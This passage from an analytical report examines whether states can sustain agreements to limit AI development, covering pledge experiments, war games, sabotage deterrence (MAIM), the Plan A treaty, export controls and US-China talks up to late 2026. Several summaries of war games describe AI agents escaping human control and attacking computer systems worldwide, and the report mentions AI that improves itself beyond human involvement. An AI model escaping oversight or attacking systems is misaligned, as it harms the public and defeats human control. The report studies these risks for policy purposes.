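|---|---|---|
| **No pledges** | 5 of 10 groups reached the target | 2 of 10 |
| **Pledges** | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With so few groups, these differences could partly be luck. If pledges made no difference, a rise at least as large as the one from two to six would still occur by chance about 8.5 per cent of the time. But behaviour within groups helps explain the pattern. In the first round in which players could choose, rich players in successful unequal groups paid an average of €3.17, compared with €2.06 in groups that failed. Poor players did not make up the difference when rich players paid less. Afterwards, 90 per cent of the poor but only 62 per cent of the rich agreed that the rich should pay more.

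Even very limited communication may help. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* compared groups of three, seven and eleven people with and without a minimal way of exchanging messages, and found that communicating sentiment and outlook reversed inaction against a shared risk.

Some of the evidence on penalties in this kind of game comes from simulations. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* (Góis, Santos and colleagues, 2019) simulated a population of 50 players who tend to copy whoever is doing well. Rewards were better at starting cooperation, and punishment at maintaining it. The best policy rewarded cooperators until half of the population was cooperating, then switched to punishing the rest. Players who copy one another are a poor model of governments, which can negotiate and plan ahead.

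### From students to officials

Students playing for a few euros may not behave as governments would. Governments have far more to lose, and can take months to negotiate with expert advice. On the other hand, Barrett and Dannenberg's students played five practice rounds, and states can't practise losing control of AI. The students also decided only for themselves, whereas elected governments in climate negotiations decide for other people, as Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) point out.

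The biggest difference is probably in what a player gains by holding back. A student who contributed nothing kept some money but gained no power over the others. A state that keeps developing AI while its rivals pause may gain a military or economic advantage over them, which none of these experiments includes. (The trade-linkage experiment let players penalise free-riders, but it did not let one player dominate the rest either.)

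Exercises with officials and experts are closer to the subject. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run hundreds of simulations of crises involving advanced AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a simulation in which the players advised the American president. They first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on building AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had reached AGI and asked for government support.

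Players who stressed the danger to humanity recommended seeking an understanding with China, even if the United States lost some of its advantage. Players who worried more about falling behind wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's. The same scenario led to different recommendations because players disagreed about which danger was greater. Nobody played the Chinese government, so the exercise can't show whether China would have accepted an understanding.

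Governments may not recognise a catastrophe as shared while it is happening. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of a scenario in which AI agents that had escaped human control attacked computer systems around the world. Players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI. A government that mistakes a loss of control for an enemy attack has a reason to retaliate when it should cooperate.

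Officials also had trouble deciding when a danger had become serious enough to act on. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which a total of 119 officials, analysts and experts faced a simulated pandemic caused by the accidental escape of an AI-generated virus. Their advice depended on earlier judgements, such as whether AI fundamentally changes biological threats and what should trigger escalation.

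*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026) describes sessions that Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using an AI model that the government had funded for cyberattacks, and then an open-weight model with the same abilities and few safeguards appeared. Without an agreed definition of a national crisis, the officials spent time debating whether they were in one. They also had to rely on the developer's own assessment of the model's risks, and found international negotiations too slow to help during the crisis.

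War games can reveal problems that planners have missed, but they are weak evidence of what governments would do. The organisers choose the players and write the scenario, and nobody suffers if the players give bad advice. Barrett and Dannenberg could compare 50 groups while changing only the width of the range. That kind of comparison isn't possible with a few war games in which the players and many other things differ.

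### Where is the danger line for AI?

AI is closer to the hardest of the student experiments, in which players did not even know the odds. At a meeting that the Federation of American Scientists (2026) held with two members of Congress and outside experts, participants broadly agreed that AI could pose serious risks, but they expected these to emerge as systems gained new abilities rather than at a single technological milestone. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a think tank, warns that the arrival of AGI might be neither a distinct event nor something outsiders could observe. Treaty proposals reflect this uncertainty, with limits on training that differ by a factor of a thousand.

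An invented example shows how this could undermine a pause. Two states have stopped at level 40 on some scale of AI capability. They believe that catastrophe, in which each would lose 100, starts at a level equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 100. One more point of capability is worth 3 to the state that gains it, but it adds 1 in 60 to the chance of catastrophe, an expected loss of about 1.7 for each state. A state that considers only itself therefore goes ahead, even though the combined expected loss of about 3.3 is greater than the gain of 3. If the states learned from shared evaluations that the danger starts between 40 and 60, the same step would mean an expected loss of 5 for each, so neither would take it.

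The evaluations would have to bring the range below 33 points, which is 100 divided by 3. Smaller improvements might achieve nothing. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, the range from 140 to 160 was a fifth as wide as the range from 100 to 200, yet every group still failed. Barrett and Dannenberg also caution that early warnings of a climate threshold may come too late or turn out to be false. AI evaluations could have the same faults. States would also have to trust the results, which is difficult if the only tests come from the developers.

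States could also agree on a red line, such as a limit on training compute or a ban on systems that can copy themselves without permission. With a red line, as with a pledge, each state knows what the others expect, and inspectors have something definite to check. But states still would not know where the real danger begins. A state that believes it can go slightly past the line without disaster will still be tempted to. By contrast, a student who left the fund €2 short of a known target faced a 90 per cent chance of losing everything.

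The other states would therefore have to penalize crossing the line themselves. In the invented example, a reliable penalty of slightly more than 1.3 for each extra point would stop both states at level 40. Barrett and Dannenberg similarly conclude that when the climate threshold is too uncertain to deter countries, a treaty needs penalties like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions.

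## Can threats and rewards hold an AI agreement together?

When fear of catastrophe is too weak to keep states to an agreement, they can threaten to punish breaches or offer to reward compliance. A threat works if the state making it can detect a breach, can punish the violator severely enough that the breach isn't worthwhile, and would be better off carrying out the threat than backing down.

*Agreements Have a Clock* includes a test for whether a state would carry out its threat. In the paper's game, a state that catches its rival secretly advancing during a pause threatens to restart its own programme. Restarting recovers some strategic control, but it costs money and makes a catastrophe more likely. The threat is credible if

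(1 − p₂)χZ > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁)Y.

In the paper's example, full strategic control is worth Z = 4, and the state would win a share χ = 0.5 of it in a race. Survival is worth Y = 1 apart from any control. Developing AI costs c = 0.8, and pausing costs d = 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe is p₁ = 0.2 if one state advances and p₂ = 0.4 if both do. If the state restarts while the other advances, it has a 0.6 chance of avoiding catastrophe and keeping control worth 2, for an expected gain of 1.2. It loses 0.6 by developing instead of pausing and 0.2 from the added risk to survival, for a total of 0.8. Since the gain is larger than the loss, the state would restart.

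This threat becomes less credible as racing gets more dangerous. If p₂ were 0.6, a state that caught its rival cheating would recover 0.8 by restarting but lose 1.0, so it would do better to keep waiting. With the other values unchanged, the threat stops being credible once p₂ passes about 0.53. A government that thinks a race would probably end in disaster needs some other way to respond to a breach.

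### Threatening to sabotage a rival

A state could instead try to stop its rival's AI programme. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that great powers would threaten to disable each other's AI projects to prevent a rival from turning a lead in AI into lasting dominance. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The threats could escalate from cyberattacks to the destruction of data centres. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the threat alone might lead states to avoid provocative projects, but states might also end up carrying out the attacks.

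Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* why such threats might be believable. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, under which neither side launches a nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return. Hendrycks and Khoja say the comparison is mainly a teaching aid. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM would stop a project before it succeeded, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. A state therefore doesn't need weapons that could survive a first strike, and the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.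 MAIM is meant to give states some years to build a more stable system with proper verification.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that the threat of sabotage may not be severe enough, because a state loses roughly as much by giving up its programme as it would if a rival sabotaged it. Suppose that winning is worth 10 to a state, building the system costs 2 and holding back brings nothing. If a rival would stop the project with probability q, trying is worth 10(1 − q) − 2 on average, so only a chance of sabotage above 80 per cent deters the state. If an agreement rewards holding back with benefits worth 2, a chance above 60 per cent is enough. Rewarding restraint can therefore make up for a less reliable threat.

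Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats of sabotage would be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money protecting its projects and would have a reason to avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it also refused all negotiation and inspection, other states would learn something about its intentions.

### Red lines, hidden projects and early strikes

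In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford argues that nuclear deterrence depends on a clear red line, a nuclear attack, and that AI development has no equivalent. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney points out that a state could expand its computing power and training runs in small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at the point where AI systems develop their successors without human involvement. David Abecassis objects that this process could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals had time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say it would take months or years, and that inspections would let states set earlier limits if necessary. They also argue that a vague threat can deter. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating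 cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, since rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. A nationwide blackout is also much easier to recognise than the moment when AI research can continue without people.

A threat to destroy data centres also depends on outsiders being able to see dangerous progress and stop it in time. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) makes this point about an earlier proposal to enforce a moratorium with airstrikes. A state could move its work to hardened underground sites or spread training across many smaller ones. Delaney counters that computing is now so concentrated that moving it would take a lot of time and money, which might let a rival catch up.

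Supporters of MAIM would rather states left their projects somewhat exposed, because this reduces the pressure on rivals to strike early. Suppose attacking a rival's project would do a state 30 units of harm, including the risk of war, and domination by the rival would do it 100. The state thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the project is a bid for domination, and will know for certain in a year. An attack now has an 80 per cent chance of working.

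| Chance that an attack would work next year | Expected cost of attacking now | Expected cost of waiting, then attacking only if necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (the rival hardens its sites) | 40 | 45 |
| 80% (the sites stay exposed) | 40 | 25 |

If the rival is hardening its sites, the state does best to attack at once, even though the project may be harmless. It can wait if the sites stay exposed, but a laboratory that a rival government can sabotage is also easier for thieves to rob.

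The most serious objection to MAIM is the risk of escalation. AI data centres are closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces, so an attack on them may look like the start of a larger war. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states might attack too early or on bad intelligence. They also suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. They argue that the race for superintelligence creates these dangers, and that MAIM would reduce them through clear warnings, inspections and gradual steps. They are probably right about the source of the danger, but they also expect governments to become more accepting of sabotage as self-defence, which would make a mistaken attack easier to justify.

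Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he sees a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months and, if they did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 per cent. These are one analyst's judgements, but they show how a threat can be likely to fail even when each step is more likely than not.

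*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States instead make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. If this worked, being second would be less frightening and there would be less reason to attack. But a more resilient AI industry is also harder to sabotage, so a country that followed this advice would weaken the threat MAIM relies on.

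### Plan A: a treaty backed by sabotage

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a treaty called Plan A that includes a threat of sabotage. *AI 2040* is a recommendation written as a story, and the project stresses that it does not expect events to go this way.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. Countries would first declare their computing infrastructure and stop all new training runs while they negotiated. Training would then restart in data centres that both sides could audit, and all AI research would be public. In the early 2030s, the two governments would together raise a shared limit on AI capability. In 2035, they would pause development once AI was about as capable as the best human experts, and use that AI to work on alignment. They would resume development in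 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* suggests that China might accept the plan because it shares some of the American fears about AI and because it is behind, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. The same essay explains that the plan avoids a fifty-year pause because arms control agreements tend to collapse and hidden projects would have more time to succeed. By the plan's estimates, inspectors could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion at first and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre.

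To enforce the deal in Plan A, the United States and China would each put its new data centres where the other could destroy them. The United States would build in Mongolia and China would build in Canada, because bombing an empty site in a third country is less likely to start a world war than bombing the rival's own territory. Chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending them permission to continue. Plan A calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", and Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, classes it as a version of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

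Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* is broadly sympathetic to the plan but doubts that this threat would hold. Under Plan A, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and about a hundredfold again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The other side would have to detect the breach, decide what to do and destroy the data centres within that time.

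A country might also choose not to carry out its threat. Suppose the United States cheated. If China destroyed the American data centres, it would lose its own in return. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry, which by then would make up most of the economy, or the United States could quickly rebuild. The United States might already have copied its best models to a safe place. China would also fall further behind in computing power, from more than half as much as the United States before the attacks to a tenth as much afterwards. This is because each country would keep some chips in storage beyond its rival's reach, and the United States would have far more of them. China would therefore carry out its threat only if it feared a runaway AI more than all these losses.

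Forethought suggests that AI systems could launch the attack automatically when they detected a breach. This would make the threat believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world's economy. Even a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each year would add up to nearly 10 per cent over a decade.

Forethought leans towards freezing the supply of chips and improving AI slowly through better software. Anyone who cheated would then have less computing power to use, and governments could still add chips later, which would be much easier than destroying them. But the resulting systems might be harder for people to understand, and software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. The choice depends partly on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. If a race were 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, making it faster would hardly matter. If the risk were only 10 per cent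 because a shortage of chips would have prevented an intelligence explosion, the build-up of chips under Plan A could make things worse.

### Paying a reluctant state to join

Plan A would also reward other countries with data centres on their territory, access to the shared AI systems and part of the wealth those systems produced. A leading state could similarly pay a follower that would otherwise gain too little from an agreement.

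In the model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a clear leader pauses and its follower races when a catastrophe would lower each state's payoff by 2. The next table shows that model with a payment added and a winner-takes-all prize.

| | Leader's expected payoff | Follower's expected payoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses, follower races | 0.51 | 0.21 | 5.7% |
| Both pause, no payment | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 |
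| Both pause, leader pays 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 |

The follower gains 0.09 by racing, but the leader loses 0.37. If both pause and the leader pays the follower between 0.09 and about 0.35, both are better off. With a larger payment, the leader would do better to race and keep the money. The extra value comes entirely from avoiding a catastrophe, so a leader that didn't believe in the danger would offer less.

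The follower also has to believe that the leader will pay. It should accept a promise of 0.2 only if it is at least 44 per cent sure of being paid. If the payment is due after the leader has built superintelligence, it may be impossible to collect.

A payment can also replace some monitoring. By month 24 of the pause in *Agreements Have a Clock*, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either state. Now suppose that the leader promises the follower 0.2 if both keep the agreement to the end. The follower has more to lose by cheating, so less monitoring deters it, and the cost to each state falls from 1.80 to 1.21. The leader ends up with 1.09 and the follower with 1.49, both better than the 1.0 from racing. A payment of 0.3 would fail, however, because the leader would then be too tempted to cheat. (This keeps the paper's assumption that the follower always has 12 months to answer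 a breakout by the leader.)

A follower may want a security guarantee more than money. *Against racing to AGI* notes that preventive war is especially plausible when a state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. Delaney considers a US promise not to overthrow China's government, but doubts that any promise would bind a country too powerful to punish. He suggests that American developers could instruct their AI systems never to help overthrow a foreign government and to block any attempt to build systems without this rule. China would need to be able to check the instructions and trust the systems to follow them. A security guarantee is therefore easier to believe if neither side gets far enough ahead to break it without being punished.

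### Export controls as a bargaining chip

In principle, the United States could reward China for restraint by relaxing export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, which China might want. The first Trump administration began restricting sales of the equipment to China, with help from the Netherlands and Japan, and the Biden administration extended the controls to the most advanced chips, according to Just Security.

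The United States has already relaxed some of its chip export controls without an AI agreement. In December 2025, The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* argued that the Trump administration had given China access to important AI chips for little in return, and that China did not want them. But Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, so they do seem to want them. If Beijing would rather build its own chip industry than depend on American supplies, access to chips may be worth less in a negotiation than the orders suggest.

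Withholding chips also hurts the American companies that sell them. In 2022 Chinese orders made up more than 20 per cent of sales at Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm, whereas the US government buys very little from most leading technology companies, according to Lawfare. These companies have a strong reason to lobby against the controls, and China may expect them to succeed even if it concedes nothing.

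If China does want the chips, selling them can undermine the agreement they were meant to buy. More chips let a follower do more of its own research, which shortens the time the leader has to answer a breakout. *Agreements Have a Clock* compares followers that all start six months behind and at the same speed, but rely to different degrees on their own research:

| Follower's own research speed, compared with the leader's | Time to catch up with a paused leader (months) | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
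|---|---|---|
| 13% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 27% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 42% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 71% | 6.0 | Never possible |

AI Frontiers suggests pegging the quality of exported chips to that of China's own chips, so that the United States would keep a fixed advantage in computing power. This would limit both the damage and the reward. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to use the threat of restricting trade to get a deal that restrains both countries.

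A reward of a given value deters cheating better if it is spread over time than if it is delivered up front. Suppose a state gets benefits worth 1 a year as long as it complies, and its discount factor is 0.9. If it cheats, it loses future benefits worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, or 9 in total, so it will resist a temptation worth up to 9. If it gets the whole value of 10 on the day it signs, it loses none of the reward by cheating later. Chips are like an upfront reward because they keep working after delivery unless the seller can switch them off. Rented access to chips or models is safer to offer because the owner can end it within minutes, though a state that fears being cut off may value it less for that reason.

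### Using threats and rewards together

Threats require less trust than rewards. A state that can disable its rival's data centres doesn't need to believe the rival's promises, although it does need to know what the rival is doing. A state also never has to carry out a threat that works, whereas rewards cost money every year and are possible only if the agreement creates enough value to pay for them.

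But a threat of sabotage, like export controls, works only if the rival believes that compliance will spare it. Sabotage makes this especially hard to believe, because a state that has prepared to attack if its rival breaks the agreement could also attack without a breach.

Hendrycks and Khoja think threats could lead to cooperation, since governments might accept inspections to avoid being sabotaged by mistake. Delaney adds that a state worried enough to attack its rival's AI projects would probably agree to a mutual slowdown. An agreement could therefore use rewards to encourage everyday compliance and reserve sabotage for a breach that nothing else would stop. Inspectors will sometimes raise false alarms, and these would do less harm under this approach because a government can restore access to a model the next day but can't undo an attack on a data centre.

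## What have states agreed on AI so far, and why no more?

By early December 2026, no two governments had agreed to limit how capable their AI systems may become. The United States and China had agreed to talk and to warn each other of incidents. Larger groups of states had issued declarations, linked their testing institutes and signed one treaty.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs, China treated the meeting mainly as part of its relations with the United States, much like climate talks, while the American delegation wanted a technical exchange about risks. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the official dialogue on AI stopped for two years. Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue in Beijing in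 May 2026, according to Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The talks left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that he wanted the two countries to agree on the main risks, including runaway agents and attacks by non-state groups, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報財經新聞.

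The presidents met in Washington that week, and each government then published its own list of results, which included three sentences on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announces a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) uses almost the same wording in the seventh of its eight items.

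The two texts differ slightly. The next exchange was to take place "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text, however, calls it AI throughout. Neither text requires anyone to develop AI more slowly or more safely.

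Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced one result on AI, an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him applying this first to "any military decisions" and then only to "major" military actions. The narrower version might allow a drone to choose its own targets. Neither government has explained how the pledge will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)).

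In China's account, Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control. The account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two presidents planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### An alert channel with no definition of an alert

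Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, officials had still not said publicly what would trigger an alert, who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). According to a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, the two sides still had to settle which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control, how quickly to report them, what information to share and what to do about a state that fails to report (玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that the two sides had left specific problems for November because time had been very short in September.

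A duty to report can be self-enforcing, but only for some incidents. Suppose a state loses 6 by reporting an incident, because the report embarrasses it and reveals information about its systems. If it stays silent and its rival traces the incident back to it, it loses 20 through retaliation and lost trust. If the chance of being traced is d, the state loses 20d on average by staying silent, so it will report only if d is above 30 per cent. An AI incident can be much harder to trace than a radioactive release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. A state therefore has the least reason to report the incidents its rival is least able to trace, even though the rival would learn the most from a warning about them.

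The receiving state also has to decide whether to believe the message. A government that had attacked on purpose could use the channel to call the attack an accident, so a warning needs supporting evidence, such as records of what the AI system did. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a voluntary channel for shared dangers such as malfunctions, loss of control and theft by third parties, with other channels for clearly hostile acts by a state. In the first hours of an incident, however, nobody may know whether it is a shared danger or a hostile act. The paper also proposes that officials exchange messages routinely, so that the channel already works when a crisis comes.

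Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend learning from the agreement under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. But a government can easily stop them, as China did in August 2022 when it cancelled the maritime talks after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The talks did not resume until 2024.

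### Declarations, institutes and a treaty

Other international initiatives involve more states, but few of them bind anyone:

| Initiative | Who takes part | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 states, including the United States and China, and the EU | Nothing binding |
| Network of AI safety institutes (2024) | Nine countries and the EU, without China | Nothing binding, but members test models together |
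| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | States that ratify it, in Europe or elsewhere | Protection of human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public bodies use AI |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Companies that supply the EU market, wherever they are | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the largest models |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue (2025) | All UN members | Nothing binding |
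| World AI Cooperation Organization (proposed by China in 2025) | Any state that joins | Nothing specified in the original proposal |
| Singapore Consensus (2025–26) | Researchers, not governments | Nothing, since it lists research priorities |

At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". This is still the clearest statement of the danger signed by both the United States and China. The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, came closest to limiting development. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI and China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold. But each company sets its own threshold, and nobody can penalise it for breaking the promise.

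Later summits gave safety less attention, and their names changed to match. Bletchley hosted the AI Safety Summit, Paris the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and New Delhi the AI Impact Summit a year later. In Paris, American vice-president JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. China signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The United States and China both endorsed the voluntary declaration from New Delhi.

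The institutes do more practical work. Government testers from countries including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya have tried common methods on the same models, which helps them see where their results differ. At the end of 2025 the institutes' network dropped "safety" from its name and described its subject as measurement, evaluation and science. China has a counterpart organisation but is not a member, so the network can't provide tests that the United States and China would both trust.

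The Council of Europe convention is binding, but it doesn't address most of the dangers from AI. It excludes national defence, lets states exempt activities that protect national security, and generally doesn't cover research on systems not yet in use. Each state can also choose how to deal with private companies. A government could therefore comply fully while its army or one of its companies trained a dangerous model.

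The EU AI Act is stricter. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train it. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover and can order it to withdraw a model from the European market. The Commission can't stop the company from training the same model in Texas or selling it in Asia. The Act also excludes military systems.

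The UN has a scientific panel of 40 experts, who summarise research without recommending policies, and a global dialogue where every government can discuss AI. Neither covers military uses. When the General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, only the United States and one other country voted against it.

### Research that rivals can share

Rivals could also cooperate on safety research without limiting their own AI, but some of that research would help a competitor. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares areas of research by the risks of working on them together. Joint work might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the other side a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a weakness in shared software. The paper concludes that verification methods and shared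 protocols may be suitable for cooperation.

Verification is also well suited to joint work, because a state is unlikely to trust an inspection tool that its rival built alone. A protocol, such as a procedure for reporting an incident, reveals little about how to build a better model. Blomquist and colleagues similarly distinguished incident response and access controls from research closely tied to AI capabilities.

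The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described is harder to classify. Two governments can safely compare rules for when to test a model and how to record the results. But sharing the questions from a test of biological knowledge could show a rival, or anyone who stole them, which steps in making a weapon the testers consider hardest. A developer that has the questions can also train its model to pass the test. Rivals could start by sharing procedures and keep the most dangerous test material to themselves.

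The Singapore Consensus, written by researchers including Americans and Chinese, likewise looks for research that gives nobody much of a competitive advantage. It compares AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which share safety information because a crash hurts both. The comparison works best for accidents that would frighten customers everywhere, and less well for discoveries that make a model both safer and more capable.

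### Does the pattern fit the theory?

The theory of self-enforcing agreements predicts that states will agree first on commitments that require little sacrifice and that nobody gains much by breaking. Agreements so far mostly fit this prediction. The United States and China have agreed to exchange views, set up an alert channel and keep humans involved in military decisions, which both armed forces have their own reasons to do. None of these requires inspectors. The binding rules either cover uses that matter little to the AI race or, like the EU's, rely on access to a market. A limit on AI development would be different, because a state that secretly broke it might gain a decisive lead.

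But this is weak evidence for the theory, since other explanations predict the same pattern. Some governments negotiated seriously over arms limits and then failed to agree on inspections, but that hasn't happened with AI. The stated aims of the US-China dialogue don't include limits. The theory also can't explain why the United States refused to sign a statement in Paris that would have placed almost no burden on it, or why it voted against a panel that only writes summaries.

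### Negotiating at home

A government may also want an agreement but be unable to get it accepted at home. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which governments bargain with each other while each also has to win over its own legislature, industries and voters. Putnam calls the deals that would win enough domestic support a government's "win-set". Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

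Suppose possible AI deals run from 0 (talks only) to 10 (a full pause with inspections), and that China's leaders could get anything up to 6 accepted at home, but the American president only up to 2. Even if both sides wanted 5, they could agree on no more than 2. A small win-set, the range of deals that would be accepted at home, can also help a negotiator get better terms. A president can truthfully say that the Senate will accept nothing more, while a government that faces little opposition at home would find that harder to claim.

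An American treaty needs votes from two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 can always block one. A president can avoid the vote by making an executive agreement, but the next president can abandon it, and China would have to take that into account. A government may also break a promise because it can't get the support it needs at home, which Putnam calls "involuntary defection." In an AI agreement, this might look exactly like cheating to the other side.

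A government also needs legal power over its own companies before it can promise what they will do. By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, but none was law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Until one passes, a president who agreed to a pause would probably have to rely on emergency powers or on the companies' consent.

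Some domestic pressure favours restraint. In July 2026, for example, AI company employees appealed in "Pacing the Frontier" for tools to slow automated AI development. The bills would also give American negotiators something to offer, by showing China that the United States could stop its own developers. But domestic politics can't be the whole explanation, because the Trump administration hasn't tried to get a limit on development through Congress.

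### A leader that doesn't want to slow down

Trump's position is probably the most direct obstacle to a limit. In September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*. At the Shenzhen summit he opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI. Bessent said that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also said in September that the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked, which leaves the decision to competing companies.

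In public, China has called for coordination and the United States has resisted it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* predicts nearly the reverse, since a clear leader in its model is readier to pause than the follower. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the model leaves out the money and military strength that a leader gains from AI during the race. Another is that American officials see little danger and expect China to race regardless. In the earlier example with a clear lead, the leader races if it expects the follower to race and considers a catastrophe as bad as a safe win is good.

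Xi's calls for coordination are not strong evidence that China would accept a limit either. A country that is behind in AI loses nothing by proposing restraint while the country ahead refuses it, and it would gain if only the country ahead slowed down. China's response to an American offer of a specific, equal limit would be better evidence of its intentions than more calls for coordination.

### Mistrust and disagreement about the danger

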